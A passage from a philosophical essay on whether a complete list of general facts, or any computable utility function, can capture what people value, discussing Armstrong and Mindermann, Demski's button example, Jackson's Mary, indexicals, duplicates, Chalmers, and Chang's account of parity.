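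Letting the idealised people choose the conditions may not settle which conditions are best, because their choice could depend on how they had already reflected. Suppose one version of Ruth reflects alone for a year and decides that solitary reflection gives the best answers, while another spends the year talking to her friends and decides that conversation does. Each approves of the method that produced her, so their approval can't decide between the two methods. Yudkowsky planned to give idealised people a similar choice, and called his definition an initial dynamic that could later replace itself. He recognised that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, though he thought they might also all lead to much the same result.

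*On the limits of idealized values* mentions circularity, indeterminacy and passivity as problems for the view that idealised attitudes determine what a person should value. It concludes that idealisation is unlikely to provide one authoritative standard unless strong factual assumptions hold. People can still decide how much weight to give the views of various imaginary versions of themselves. That conclusion seems right unless nearly every reasonable method of idealisation leads to the same verdicts, which nobody has been able to test.

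Defining right and wrong by what idealised people would decide also gives those people nothing to think about. *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* illustrates this with Bob, in whose language something is water if and only if Bob would decide that it is water after unlimited time and thought. If Bob used this as his test, he could only ask what he would decide, which depends on what he would decide, and so on without end, so he needs to examine the liquid instead. Similarly, an idealised Ruth who wants to know whether she wronged Paul has to think about Paul, her promise and the visit. A definition based on her verdict might give the right answer, but she couldn't learn from it what makes that answer right.

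### What behaviour leaves open

These definitions rely on separating what people want from the mistakes they make. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. They modelled a person as a *reward function*, which scores each outcome by how much the person values it, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions.

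Suppose Ruth can visit Paul or stay at home, and she visits. At least three combinations explain her choice:

| Ruth's planner | Reward for visiting | Reward for staying at home | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Visits |
| Perverse: chooses the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Visits |
| Indifferent: visits whatever the rewards are | Any number | Any number | Visits |

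In the first row, Ruth wants to visit. In the second, she would rather not, but she does the opposite of what she wants. In the third, her behaviour is no evidence of what she wants. Watching more of her choices wouldn't help, because reversing both the rewards and the planner would still predict every choice. Asking her wouldn't help either, because talking is also behaviour, and the Ruth in the second row would say she was glad she came because she least wanted to say it.

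These explanations look absurd, and a scientist would normally reject them in favour of the simplest explanation that fits, following the Occam's razor of the title. But reversing the rewards and the planner takes only a few lines of code, so the second row is almost as simple as the first. The third row needs only a description of Ruth's behaviour, and any program that computes her behaviour from her values already provides one.

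The truth about Ruth may be more complicated than all three. Perhaps she cares about Paul but dreads hospitals and often forgets the time. Separating her values from her mistakes in this way takes more information than describing her behaviour alone, so a machine that looked for the simplest explanation might choose a wrong one.

Choosing between the explanations requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Fred may have chosen box A because he wanted the diamond and guessed wrong, or because he wanted an empty box. If he looks disappointed when he opens it, people sensibly assume that he guessed wrong, but his choice and expression don't prove it.

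The difficulty remains even with a perfect simulation of Ruth's brain. The simulation would show what she would do and say in every situation, all of which would still fit the three rows. Scientists could search it for signals that track how much she enjoys things, but they would have to assume that such a signal represents what she values, rather than a habit or a craving she would like to lose.

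People constantly make assumptions like these about each other and are often right, so engineers could try to build the assumptions into a machine. The result is therefore a problem mainly for a machine that starts only from behaviour. It also applies beyond definitions of ideal reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that several common ways of training AI on human choices or feedback assume that a reward function represents human preferences well. These methods need some view of how preferences lead to behaviour, whether or not their designers state it.

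### A concern that no program can evaluate

A program that matched all of Ruth's verdicts might still be unable to tell whether the things she cares about have happened. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of rational agents, gave a simple example in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020).

He was arguing against a view he called *reductive utility*. On this view, a complete set of independent statements about basic physical things describes each possible world. A utility function gives each world a number, and some program can compute that number to any desired accuracy. The idea that such statements describe each world is close to the picture in the *Tractatus*.

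Demski's example is a button that someone can press on any day of an endless future. A history is worth 10 if the person presses the button at some time, and −10 if they never do. Write 0 for each day without a press and 1 for a day with one, so that a first press on the fourth day looks like 0001. No program can compute the value of every history:

1. Suppose a program always halts and gives the value of any endless history to within 1.
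2. Give it the history in which every day is 0. This is worth −10, so the program prints a number between −11 and −9.
3. Because the program halts, it has looked at only finitely many days. Let N be the last day it looked at.
4. Now give it a history with 0 on every day up to N and 1 on the next day. This is worth 10.
5. The program finds the same digits as before wherever it looks, so it prints the same number, which is at least 19 too low.
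6. Therefore no such program exists.

Without a deadline, a program can report a press when it finds one, but it can never report that there won't be one, because wherever it stopped, there would be more digits to check. A faster computer would have the same problem. If the person had to press the button within 1,000 days, a program could check 1,000 digits and answer.

Some real concerns have this form. Someone may hope that humanity will never die out, or that somebody will eventually solve a particular mathematical problem. If the future is endless, no finite stretch of it is enough to confirm that humanity will never die out or that the problem will never be solved.

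This is consistent with the argument from the brain. Ruth could want someone to press the button, and a program that copied her would express the same wish. Neither could examine an endless history and discover that nobody ever had. Like Ruth's promise that depended on whether a program stops, the wish is easy to state, but no program can always determine whether it is fulfilled.

Demski's solution was to assign values to propositions (statements that may be true or false) instead of whole worlds. He based this on a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent doesn't have to evaluate a complete history. If P is the probability it currently assigns to ever pressing the button, the value of its situation is 10 ×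 P − 10 × (1 − P), which equals 20P − 10.

Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 that it will do so on the second, and so on. Each day without a press makes it less hopeful:

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
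| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The agent can compute every number in this table, although no program can compute the utility function behind them. It can also calculate that pressing the button now would raise the value to 10, so it presses the button.

Demski thought this approach also had advantages for ordinary concerns. A utility function over physical worlds must compute from the positions of particles whether a world contains beauty or friendship. If values attach to propositions, an agent can assign a value directly to "Paul has a visitor". Demski found it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

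A critical review of the post objected that the probabilities may be uncomputable too. Suppose someone writes a random program by tossing a coin, runs it, and presses the button when it stops. A program can compute the chance of a press on any given day by running all the programs short enough to matter for as many steps as they would have run by then. But no program can compute the chance that the button is ever pressed to any desired accuracy, because that would require knowing how many programs eventually stop. The review also questioned whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, since researchers don't yet fully understand the computable ones.

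Demski conceded that he had set up a false choice by combining several points that people could accept separately. He still thought that uncomputable values seem more natural if an agent has expectations about propositions than if it has to calculate the value of whole worlds. He hoped to handle the harder cases with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent can't yet prove or disprove. The method requires only that nobody can easily exploit these probabilities by betting against the agent, so they don't have to be exactly right.

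If each day's delay brought some benefit, an agent using logical induction might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it would eventually press it. Its beliefs would be coherent at every stage. Demski saw this as a problem for people who build such systems, because they might strongly object to what the system did. He didn't yet know what feedback would prevent it.

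## Conscious experience, one's own place in the world, and particular people

An agent of the kind Demski described can assign a value directly to "Paul has a visitor". But this statement leaves out much of what Paul cares about. He is in pain, and perhaps no statement could convey how the pain feels. He wants the pain to stop because it is his, which isn't the same as wanting the patient in bed 4 to feel better. He also wants the visitor to be Ruth, not a stranger who looks and talks exactly like her.

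We call a fact *general* if someone can state it without using a name, pointing at anything, or saying "I", "here" or "now". If a complete list of general facts omits conscious experience, one's own place in the world, or particular people, no amount of logic or computing power applied to the list can recover what it omits.

### Mary and the colour red

Before he argued that ethical properties are descriptive, Frank Jackson argued in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) that physical descriptions leave something out. He wrote that someone could tell him everything physical about a living brain without telling him about the hurtfulness of pains or the pangs of jealousy. Many philosophers didn't find this obvious, so he invented Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision,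 including the causes and effects of each brain state, before she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, put the argument in roughly this form:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. On her release, she learns something about other people, namely what it is like for them to see red.
3. So before her release, she didn't know everything about them.
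4. Therefore some truths about people are not physical truths.

Mary's own experience of red is new, so nobody could have known about it in advance. The second premise is about other people, who had been seeing red all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of people in one survey agreed that Mary in her room wouldn't know what it is like to see red. The same entry mentions Knut Nordby, a real psychologist in a similar position, who specialised in colour vision but saw no colours.

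Pain matters more than colour to most people. A doctor on Paul's ward might be one of the few people born unable to feel pain. She could know which of his nerves are firing and predict that he will ask for morphine. If Jackson's argument is sound, she is still missing a fact about Paul's pain, and that fact may be what makes him want the pain to stop.

The argument targets *physicalism*, the view that the world is entirely physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that the argument moves from the claim that some truths can't be deduced from the physical truths to the claim that the physical truths don't determine them. These claims are different. For example, Jackson himself noted in 1982 that two worlds alike in every natural respect must be equally beautiful, even if nobody can reduce beauty to anything natural.

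Someone who accepts the conclusion can still hold that facts determine values. "Paul's pain feels like that" is a descriptive statement, and Wittgenstein's big book was supposed to include every state of mind. But the basic facts would then have to include facts about experience, which would count against Yudkowsky's thesis that everything meaningful is physical or logical.

It is less clear that a book could convey such facts. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that Jackson's argument would count equally against the view that experiences are non-physical. If someone who held that view lectured to Mary on her black-and-white television, she still wouldn't learn what red is like. Jackson replied that such lectures wouldn't tell her everything about experience. His reply answers the objection, but it also suggests that no lecture could tell her everything.

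Some philosophers therefore think the argument really challenges *objectivism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the view that an objective description of the world can be complete, so nobody needs a particular kind of experience to understand any part of reality. If objectivism is false, physical facts might still determine how Paul's pain feels, but the doctor couldn't learn how it feels by reading.

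### What Mary gains

The American philosopher David Lewis denied that Mary learns any fact. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) used the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. No lesson in physics or physiology will teach a person what it tastes like, but he argued that knowing the taste is a set of abilities. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

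Lewis compared people to a machine with two parts. One part is a data bank that stores and reasons about what it is told. The other makes a template of each pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. If the machine has only a full description of a pattern, it may be unable to make the template. It then lacks an ability but not information, except in the sense that its information isn't in a usable form.

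Jackson answered by extending Mary's story. After seeing the tomato, she remembers a lecture about whether anyone can know other people's minds and starts to wonder whether red looks the same to others as it does to her. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so she must be worrying about something else. Jackson thought this could only be a fact about other people.

In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) continued to defend the claim that knowing what an experience is like just is having the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Earl Conee, in which a woman called Martha can visualise any shade halfway between two shades she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red is halfway between burgundy and fire red. She now has the ability to imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it looks like until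 she uses that ability.

A more popular reply among physicalists is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. A person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. Similarly, Mary already knew all about a property of people's brains under its scientific name. When she sees the tomato, she gains a new concept of the same property, which she could get only by having the experience. The third step of Jackson's argument may then be true in that she gains knowledge, but the fourth doesn't follow.

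Critics answer that people identify the morning star and the evening star by two different properties, visibility in the morning and visibility in the evening. If Mary's two concepts work the same way, the new one needs its own property, such as how red feels, and her earlier knowledge would again have left out a fact. Brian Loar replied that her new concept picks out the brain property directly, because she just recognises it. That would avoid the extra property, though critics doubt that recognition alone explains why the redness seems so vividly present to her.

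*Illusionists* think experience lacks the special inner qualities that philosophers attribute to it. *Are Feels Real?* reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Keith Frankish says that illusionists don't deny that people see, hear and feel pain, and reject only a theory about what such experiences are. If illusionists are right, Mary can't learn about the special quality of red experiences, because there isn't one.

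This bears on values, since many people think that pain is bad because of how it feels. *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* argues that illusionists must either accept that value is linked to this felt quality, and perhaps revise their views about what is good and bad, or explain why there is no such link. *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (Frankish, 2024) defends illusionism against ethical objections. An illusionist can point out that Paul still dreads the next spasm, can't concentrate and begs for the pain to stop. Whether these things are all that is bad about his pain is much the same question as whether the doctor is missing anything.

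### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson eventually rejected his own argument. As Jackson, in *Postscript on Qualia*, explains, he came to think that someone could in principle deduce what red is like from enough physical information. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, such as light from the tomato and its effects on her brain.
2. People shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of those opinions' causes requires.
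3. Therefore Mary shouldn't conclude that she has learned about anything non-physical.

He also had an explanation for why the original argument seems so convincing. It normally takes a lot of work to discover complicated relations between things, such as whether a drug slows a disease. The senses tell us about such relations at once, so sensing feels like contact with something simple.

In an interview, Frank Jackson compared this with recognising a face (*Conversation with Frank Jackson*, Sobrado, 2025). A person can learn that they have met somebody before by being told or by recognising them. He also gave the example of a patient who tells the doctor that a pain is moving down their arm, although nothing is literally travelling down it. On his current view, the patient is aware of how the experience represents their body, and mistakes this for a property of the experience itself.

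The first premise rules out non-physical experiences affecting the brain, so it won't persuade someone who believes they do. Jackson's positive view also fits colours better than pain. The doctor who has never felt pain may know exactly what damage Paul's experience represents, but it is hard to see how she could work out from that alone why he minds it so much.

Jackson's later view implies that a perfect reasoner could work out from physical data what pain is like. Lewis's view, and the view that Mary gains a new concept, imply only that the data include every *fact* about pain. On either of these views, a machine could store every fact about Paul's pain but lack an ability or a concept that Paul has. The machine might still make good decisions about morphine, as the doctor might.

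### The shopper and the two gods

Jackson pointed out that when a man sees a colour, he knows what his experience is like and also that *he himself* is having it. However much other people learn about him, they can't gain that second piece of knowledge, so the doctor can't share it with Paul either. Jackson didn't count this against physicalism, because people who believe experiences are non-physical face the same limit.

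Words like "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*. They refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. The American philosopher John Perry showed why they matter in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them they were making a mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round, until he realised that he was the shopper. Then he stopped and straightened the sack in his trolley.

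Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe "*I* am making a mess". A better description of the shopper wouldn't have been enough, since he could have believed "John Perry is making a mess" and kept walking if he had forgotten that he was John Perry. No belief without an indexical such as "I" explains his behaviour in the same way.

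More facts might not have been enough to help Perry. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, published the same year, Lewis imagined two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every proposition that is true of their world, including everything that each of them does, but neither knows which god he is. This kind of ignorance seems possible, and if it is, someone can know everything in the book of all facts and still have something to learn.

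### Fearing one's own pain

A hospital case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows that what people care about can depend on this missing knowledge. A patient wakes up and can't remember whether he has had his operation. The operation is safe but very painful, surgeons can't use an anaesthetic, and afterwards the hospital makes patients forget it. A nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which of them this patient is.

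| If he is | His operation | Pain still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Ten hours, yesterday | None |
| Patient B | One hour, later today | One hour |

The man hopes that he is patient A, although A suffered ten times as much as patient B will. He knows that B will be in pain this afternoon and may feel sorry for B, but he doesn't yet know whether to be afraid. The nurse could add B's height, medical history and favourite song, but these details would frighten him only if he recognised himself in them. So his fear for himself differs from a fear that somebody of a certain description will suffer.

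Suppose the man cares only about his own future pain and counts each hour as −1. His situation is then worth 0 to him if he is A and −1 if he is B. The general facts, including the total of eleven hours of pain, are the same in both cases, so a function that takes only those facts as input can't give 0 in one case and −1 in the other.

This looks like a pair of cases with the same facts and different values, which neither Wittgenstein nor Moore produced, though the value here is value *to the man*. Moral verdicts don't seem to vary in the same way. If the hospital is wrong to operate without warning patient B, it is wrong whichever patient is thinking about it. The example is therefore compatible with the claim that general facts determine right and wrong, but not with the broader claim that they determine everything people care about.

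### Adding a marker to the description

The usual change is a small one, which is to make the function take a *centred world* as its input. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" sign. Lewis, who took the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, used it to describe his gods, who live in the same world at different centres and don't know which centre is theirs. Parfit's patient also has one world to consider and two possible centres, so the function can give 0 at one centre and −1 at the other.

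Lewis also proposed that to hold such a belief is to attribute a property to oneself. When Perry stopped, he had begun to attribute to himself the property of making a mess. Anyone can report this without using an indexical. A nurse can write that Paul wants himself to be free of pain, and the book of all facts can include this want along with everyone else's, but readers can't learn from the book which person they are.

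The marker contains little information. About eight billion people are alive, and 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of them, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A few dozen more would fix the time to the second. But the marker has to come from the reader's own situation. Nobody could print it in a book for general use, because the sentence "You are patient B" would be false whenever patient A read it.

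Programs can handle this easily. A phone combines a map that is the same for everyone with a signal that shows where that phone is. Copying a concern from one person to another requires more care, because "I" then refers to someone else. If a program copied Paul's wish "I don't want to be in pain" word for word, the wish would be about the program, so to help Paul it needs the wish that Paul not be in pain.

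Perry later argued that Mary's discovery is also indexical. On his account, when she sees the tomato she thinks "So seeing red is like *this*", and "this" refers to a physical property she already knew about. The comparison is attractive but limited, because Mary knew who and where she was before she left the room. If she didn't yet know what seeing red is like, being told her position wouldn't have helped.

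### Duplicates

Suppose a machine scans your daughter, builds an exact copy and takes the original away. The copy has her face, her jokes and all her memories, and she loves you. Most parents would want their own daughter back, even if no test could tell the two apart. If they considered the exchange beforehand, they would also think they'd lose something even if they never found out about it. So they don't simply love whoever has their daughter's qualities. Dreyfus's man in love likewise wouldn't accept another woman with the same qualities as the one he loves.

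Names work in a similar way. Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, that a name isn't short for a description. Many people know Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had done the work and Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. The name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, although the description would fit Schmidt. Kripke suggested that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers that leads back to the person who first received it.

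Suppose Ruth believes that Paul pulled her out of a river when they were children, and then learns that another boy did. She may transfer her gratitude to the other boy, since in this case it seems to be for whoever fits the description "the boy who rescued me". But Paul is still her friend, because her friendship seems to be with him in particular, whether or not he fits that description.

People can be attached to things as well. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a pencil eraser he had used for over forty years. It had worn down from a cube to something like a ball. He would have hated to lose it, even if someone had offered him another with the same shape and dingy colour.

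Cohen distinguished this *personal* valuing, which depends on a person's own connection with a thing, from *particular* valuing, which is valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is. Anyone can value a fine old building in this second sense. He thought that someone who would destroy a good thing whenever they could replace it with a slightly better one was treating things as mere containers for value. Suppose a museum could replace a painting that has 10 units of value with one that has 11, but only by burning the first. On Cohen's view, the museum should refuse, though he accepted that a large enough gain could justify losing something valuable.

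A function can reproduce those choices. If the museum subtracts 3 whenever it destroys an existing work, the swap is worth 11 − 3 = 8, which is less than 10. A replacement worth 20 would be worth 17 after the subtraction, enough to justify the loss. Cohen might object that this still treats attachment as a quantity, but the function gives the verdicts he wanted in these two cases, as long as its input identifies the existing painting.

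### Whether history is enough

You can tell the original from the copy by their histories. Your daughter was born years ago and you looked after her when she was ill, while the copy came out of a machine last night. These are facts, so a complete list would include them. Museums use ownership records in the same way to distinguish a painting from a perfect forgery. The duplicate therefore doesn't show that two cases can have the same facts but different values.

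In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that a parent's reason for loving a child is their relationship and its history, which a copy of the child can't inherit. But it is hard to say which part of the history matters. If you learned after ten years that the hospital had given you the wrong baby, "the child who was born to me" would describe a stranger, and you would probably go on loving the child you raised. "The child I raised" is a better description, but memories of raising a child could also be false, so Kripke's point applies again.

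One could look for a description that can't pick out the wrong child in this way, such as "the child whose effects on me produced this love". It identifies the right child in ordinary cases, but it can't do so without the indexicals "me" and "this".

To see why, suppose a distant planet is exactly like ours, including its whole history. A parent just like you lives there, with a daughter just like yours. Any general description that fits your daughter also fits the other girl, however much history it includes. You would still care a great deal about which of them was ill. Only a description such as "*my* daughter" or "the girl on *this* planet" can pick out yours.

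So particular people may not need a separate entry in the list of facts. Once the parent's position is marked, the child's relation to it is enough to identify her. The same probably goes for Cohen's eraser and for Paul's wish to see Ruth. This doesn't explain why people love whom they love, and a parent might say that she loves her daughter herself, not whoever stands in a certain relation to her. But history and a marker of position would let a program tell whether Paul's visitor was really Ruth.

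Even a connection to the past can't always single out one person. If a machine divided your daughter in two and rebuilt each half into a complete girl, both would have the same connection to her past, and perhaps neither would be more truly your daughter than the other. There may be no settled answer about which girl a parent's love would follow, so a description that didn't choose between them wouldn't be leaving anything out.

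### Chalmers's list of basic truths

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers tried to say exactly what a complete list would need. In *Constructing the World* (2012), he argued that all truths follow from a limited base with four parts:

| Part of the base | What it contains | What would be missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical truths | The complete physical description of the world | Nearly everything about Paul's ward |
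| Truths about experience | What each conscious being's experiences are like | What Mary learns, if Jackson's original argument is right |
| Indexical truths | Who "I" am and when "now" is | Which god, or which patient, one is |
| "That's all" | A statement that there is nothing beyond what the other parts require | Whether the list is complete |

Russell needed something like the last part too. Someone who accepts Jackson's later view can delete the second row, because on that view the first row implies it.

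Chalmers claimed that an ideal reasoner who knew the base could work out every other truth without making any further observations. He illustrated this with an imaginary device called a *Cosmoscope*, which stores the whole base, lets its user zoom in on any place and time, and calculates what would have happened if things had gone differently. It also has a "you are here" marker. For truths about experience, it uses virtual reality to put the user into the relevant state, so the doctor would learn what Paul's pain is like by feeling it rather than by reading a description.

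The base doesn't list names either. People who hear Kripke's story about Schmidt can tell that "Gödel" still refers to Gödel, and Chalmers takes this ability as evidence for his view. If speakers can work out what a name refers to once they know enough about the situation, the base needs no separate facts about which person is Paul.

He claims not only that the basic truths determine the rest, but that someone could work out the rest from them. But his ideal reasoner has unlimited time and memory and doesn't have to follow a program, so the claim doesn't imply that values are computable, let alone that anyone could put them into a short rule.

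Chalmers leaves moral truths out of the base and treats them as a hard case. If people can know basic moral principles by reflection alone, an ideal reasoner could combine those principles with the non-moral facts and reach the right verdicts. If there are no moral truths, as some non-cognitivists think, the base isn't missing any. The difficulty arises if moral truths exist but reflection on the other facts would never reveal them. Chalmers would then have to add some of them to the base.

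Philosophers have asked the same question with a moral version of Mary, who knows every natural fact and wonders what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is that moral properties are natural properties, but moral concepts are isolated from natural ones. If so, Mary might know about the natural property that is wrongness without being able to tell that it is wrongness. Ruth could be in that position with a Cosmoscope. She could watch Paul's evening, feel his disappointment and find herself on the map. Whether she could then deduce that she had wronged him would depend on whether reflection can cross the gap Hume pointed out between what is and what ought to be.

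## Whether a single number can represent what people care about

In Parfit's example, a patient valued his situation at 0 or −1, and in Cohen's, a museum compared a swap worth 8 with a painting worth 10. Both examples rely on the assumption that a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome, can represent what someone cares about. Demski objected that there are utility functions no program can compute. A simpler objection is that people sometimes can't rank two options, so no single number per option could match their preferences.

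### When preferences have a utility function

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions on a person's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains them with apples, bananas and chocolate. The table applies them to Ruth, who can visit Paul, have dinner with her sister or stay at home.

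| Condition | What it requires of Ruth |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If she prefers the visit to the dinner, and the dinner to staying at home, she prefers the visit to staying at home |
| Independence | If she prefers the visit to the dinner, she prefers "heads I visit, tails I stay at home" to "heads I have dinner, tails I stay at home" |
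| Continuity | If she ranks the dinner between the other two, some gamble between the visit and staying at home is exactly as attractive as the dinner |

Anyone who meets all four conditions has a utility function and ranks gambles by their average utility. We can find Ruth's by assigning 1 to the visit and 0 to staying at home. If she finds a guaranteed dinner as attractive as a 70% chance of the visit and a 30% chance of staying at home, the dinner gets 0.7. An even chance of visiting or staying at home has an average utility of 0.5, so she would rather have the dinner. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

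In the New Statesman (2021), the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang objected that AI treats values like lengths or weights. The pleasure of playing with a puppy, she wrote, can't go on the same scale as the joy of holding a newborn child. But a utility of 0.7 represents which gambles a person would accept, not an amount of pleasure, and people can accept gambles without having a common unit for friendship and food. A better objection is that real preferences break one of the four conditions, and completeness is the most obvious candidate.

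### Two careers and a small raise

Suppose Ruth's niece has to choose between becoming a corporate lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses this choice to present an argument that she credits to Ronald de Sousa:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with an extra $1,000 is better than the same career without it.
3. The law career with the extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophy career.
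4. If the two original careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other.
5. Therefore neither original career is better, and they aren't equally good either.

No utility function fits these judgements. If the niece prefers neither career, both must get the same number, say 3. Law with the extra money must then get a number above 3, which ranks it above philosophy.

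One reply is that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and the niece just doesn't know which. Chang answers with a choice between a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea. A person can judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She isn't missing information, since she is the authority on how they taste to her. A sceptic could accept this for drinks and still insist that careers have a ranking the niece doesn't know.

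Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a particular judgement. If the lawyer's salary is low enough, philosophy is the better career, and if it is high enough, law is. Suppose that one dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one. Then at some salary in between, neither is better. They can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar raise would turn the worse career into the better one. Someone who believes in exact values will say that one particular dollar does make the difference, even if nobody can tell which.

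The coffee and tea seem to me the more convincing case, and one case is enough to show that some preferences are incomplete.

### More than one utility function

A *set* of utility functions can represent the niece's preferences. Suppose she has two, one giving more weight to money and security, the other giving more weight to interesting work. She prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both.

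| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 5 | 1 |
| Law with an extra $1,000 (A+) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Philosophy (B) | 1 | 5 |

A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so she prefers it. A scores higher than B on the first function but lower on the second, so she prefers neither. She also has no preference between A+ and B, for the same reason, and a single number couldn't reproduce that judgement. Averaging the two scores would give A and B 3 each and A+ 3.5, which would rank A+ above B. With both functions, a large enough raise can still settle the choice. If every extra $1,000 adds 0.5 to both scores, $8,000 brings law level with philosophy on the second function, and $9,000 puts it ahead on both.

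Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann worked out a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. One argument for keeping completeness is that people without it can trade themselves into a worse position. The niece has no preference between A+ and B, so she might swap A+ for B and then B for A, losing $1,000. But she can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing any later option that is worse than one she had before.

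Gambles raise a harder problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the law contract and which gets the philosophy one, then adds $1,000 to the left envelope. If the money is worth 0.5 in either career, the left envelope averages 3.5 on both functions and the right one averages 3, so by this rule the niece should take the left one. Yet she knows that if she opened both envelopes, she wouldn't prefer what was in the left one. Some philosophers therefore think agreement among all the functions is the wrong test.

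### Whether the careers are on a par

Many philosophers conclude that the two careers are *incomparable*. Chang thinks they are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. To argue for it, she supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If a small change in one respect can never make comparable things incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

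Chang's argument looks like the ancient paradox of the heap: if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that if "comparable" is vague, Chang's argument is most plausibly such a paradox, and that if the word is precise, the argument either assumes what it should prove or won't convince anyone who doubts it. The philosopher Boot rejects the premise about small changes and sides with Joseph Raz, who regards such options as incomparable.

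Chang replies that parity differs from vagueness. People can settle whether a borderline case counts as bald by choosing a stricter or looser meaning of "bald". Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that someone facing vagueness, ignorance or incomparability may toss a coin, but that parity alone never makes this permissible. Tossing a coin seems wrong when choosing a career but fine when choosing between two puddings, which suggests that the importance of the choice matters more than the relation between the options. Chang could answer that a coin saves time when little is at stake, a reason she counts as external to the options.

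The set of utility functions doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability, since the niece has no preference in either case. A program could use an extra label to record which one applies, so Chang's theory is a problem for utility functions but not for programs in general.

### Creating a reason by committing

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang said people can resolve a hard choice by *committing* to one option. If the niece commits to philosophy, her commitment itself gives her a new reason to be a philosopher. She wouldn't have that reason if she drifted into philosophy because it was the easiest path. Dreyfus's man in love similarly came to need one particular woman only after meeting her.

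One objection is that if the niece has a better reason to commit to philosophy than to law, the two careers weren't on a par. If she doesn't, her commitment seems as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang accepts that the other reasons don't settle the choice, but thinks a person can create a new reason by an act of will. A sceptic might say that the niece has only changed what she wants. Either way, her preferences are different afterwards. She might drop the first utility function, leaving philosophy ahead of the better-paid law career by 5 to 1.5. A program could record this change afterwards, but the original two functions didn't determine which one she would drop.

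Chang says that machines can't exercise this power for people. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) also argue that robots can't use commitments to break ties the way she thinks people do. Her solution is a "parity model", in which an AI has a fourth possible answer besides better, worse and equal, and hands the decision back to a human when that answer applies (The Dartmouth, *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values*, 2024). A British grant for AI safety supports her work on the model, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

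Chang's interviewer objected that a machine without the fourth answer would go wrong only in hard cases, where neither option is better anyway. Chang compared such a machine to parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but a child who always obeyed would become the person the parents wanted. This is a good reason to let people make their own decisions. But it would apply just as well if the options were exactly equal, so it doesn't depend on parity.

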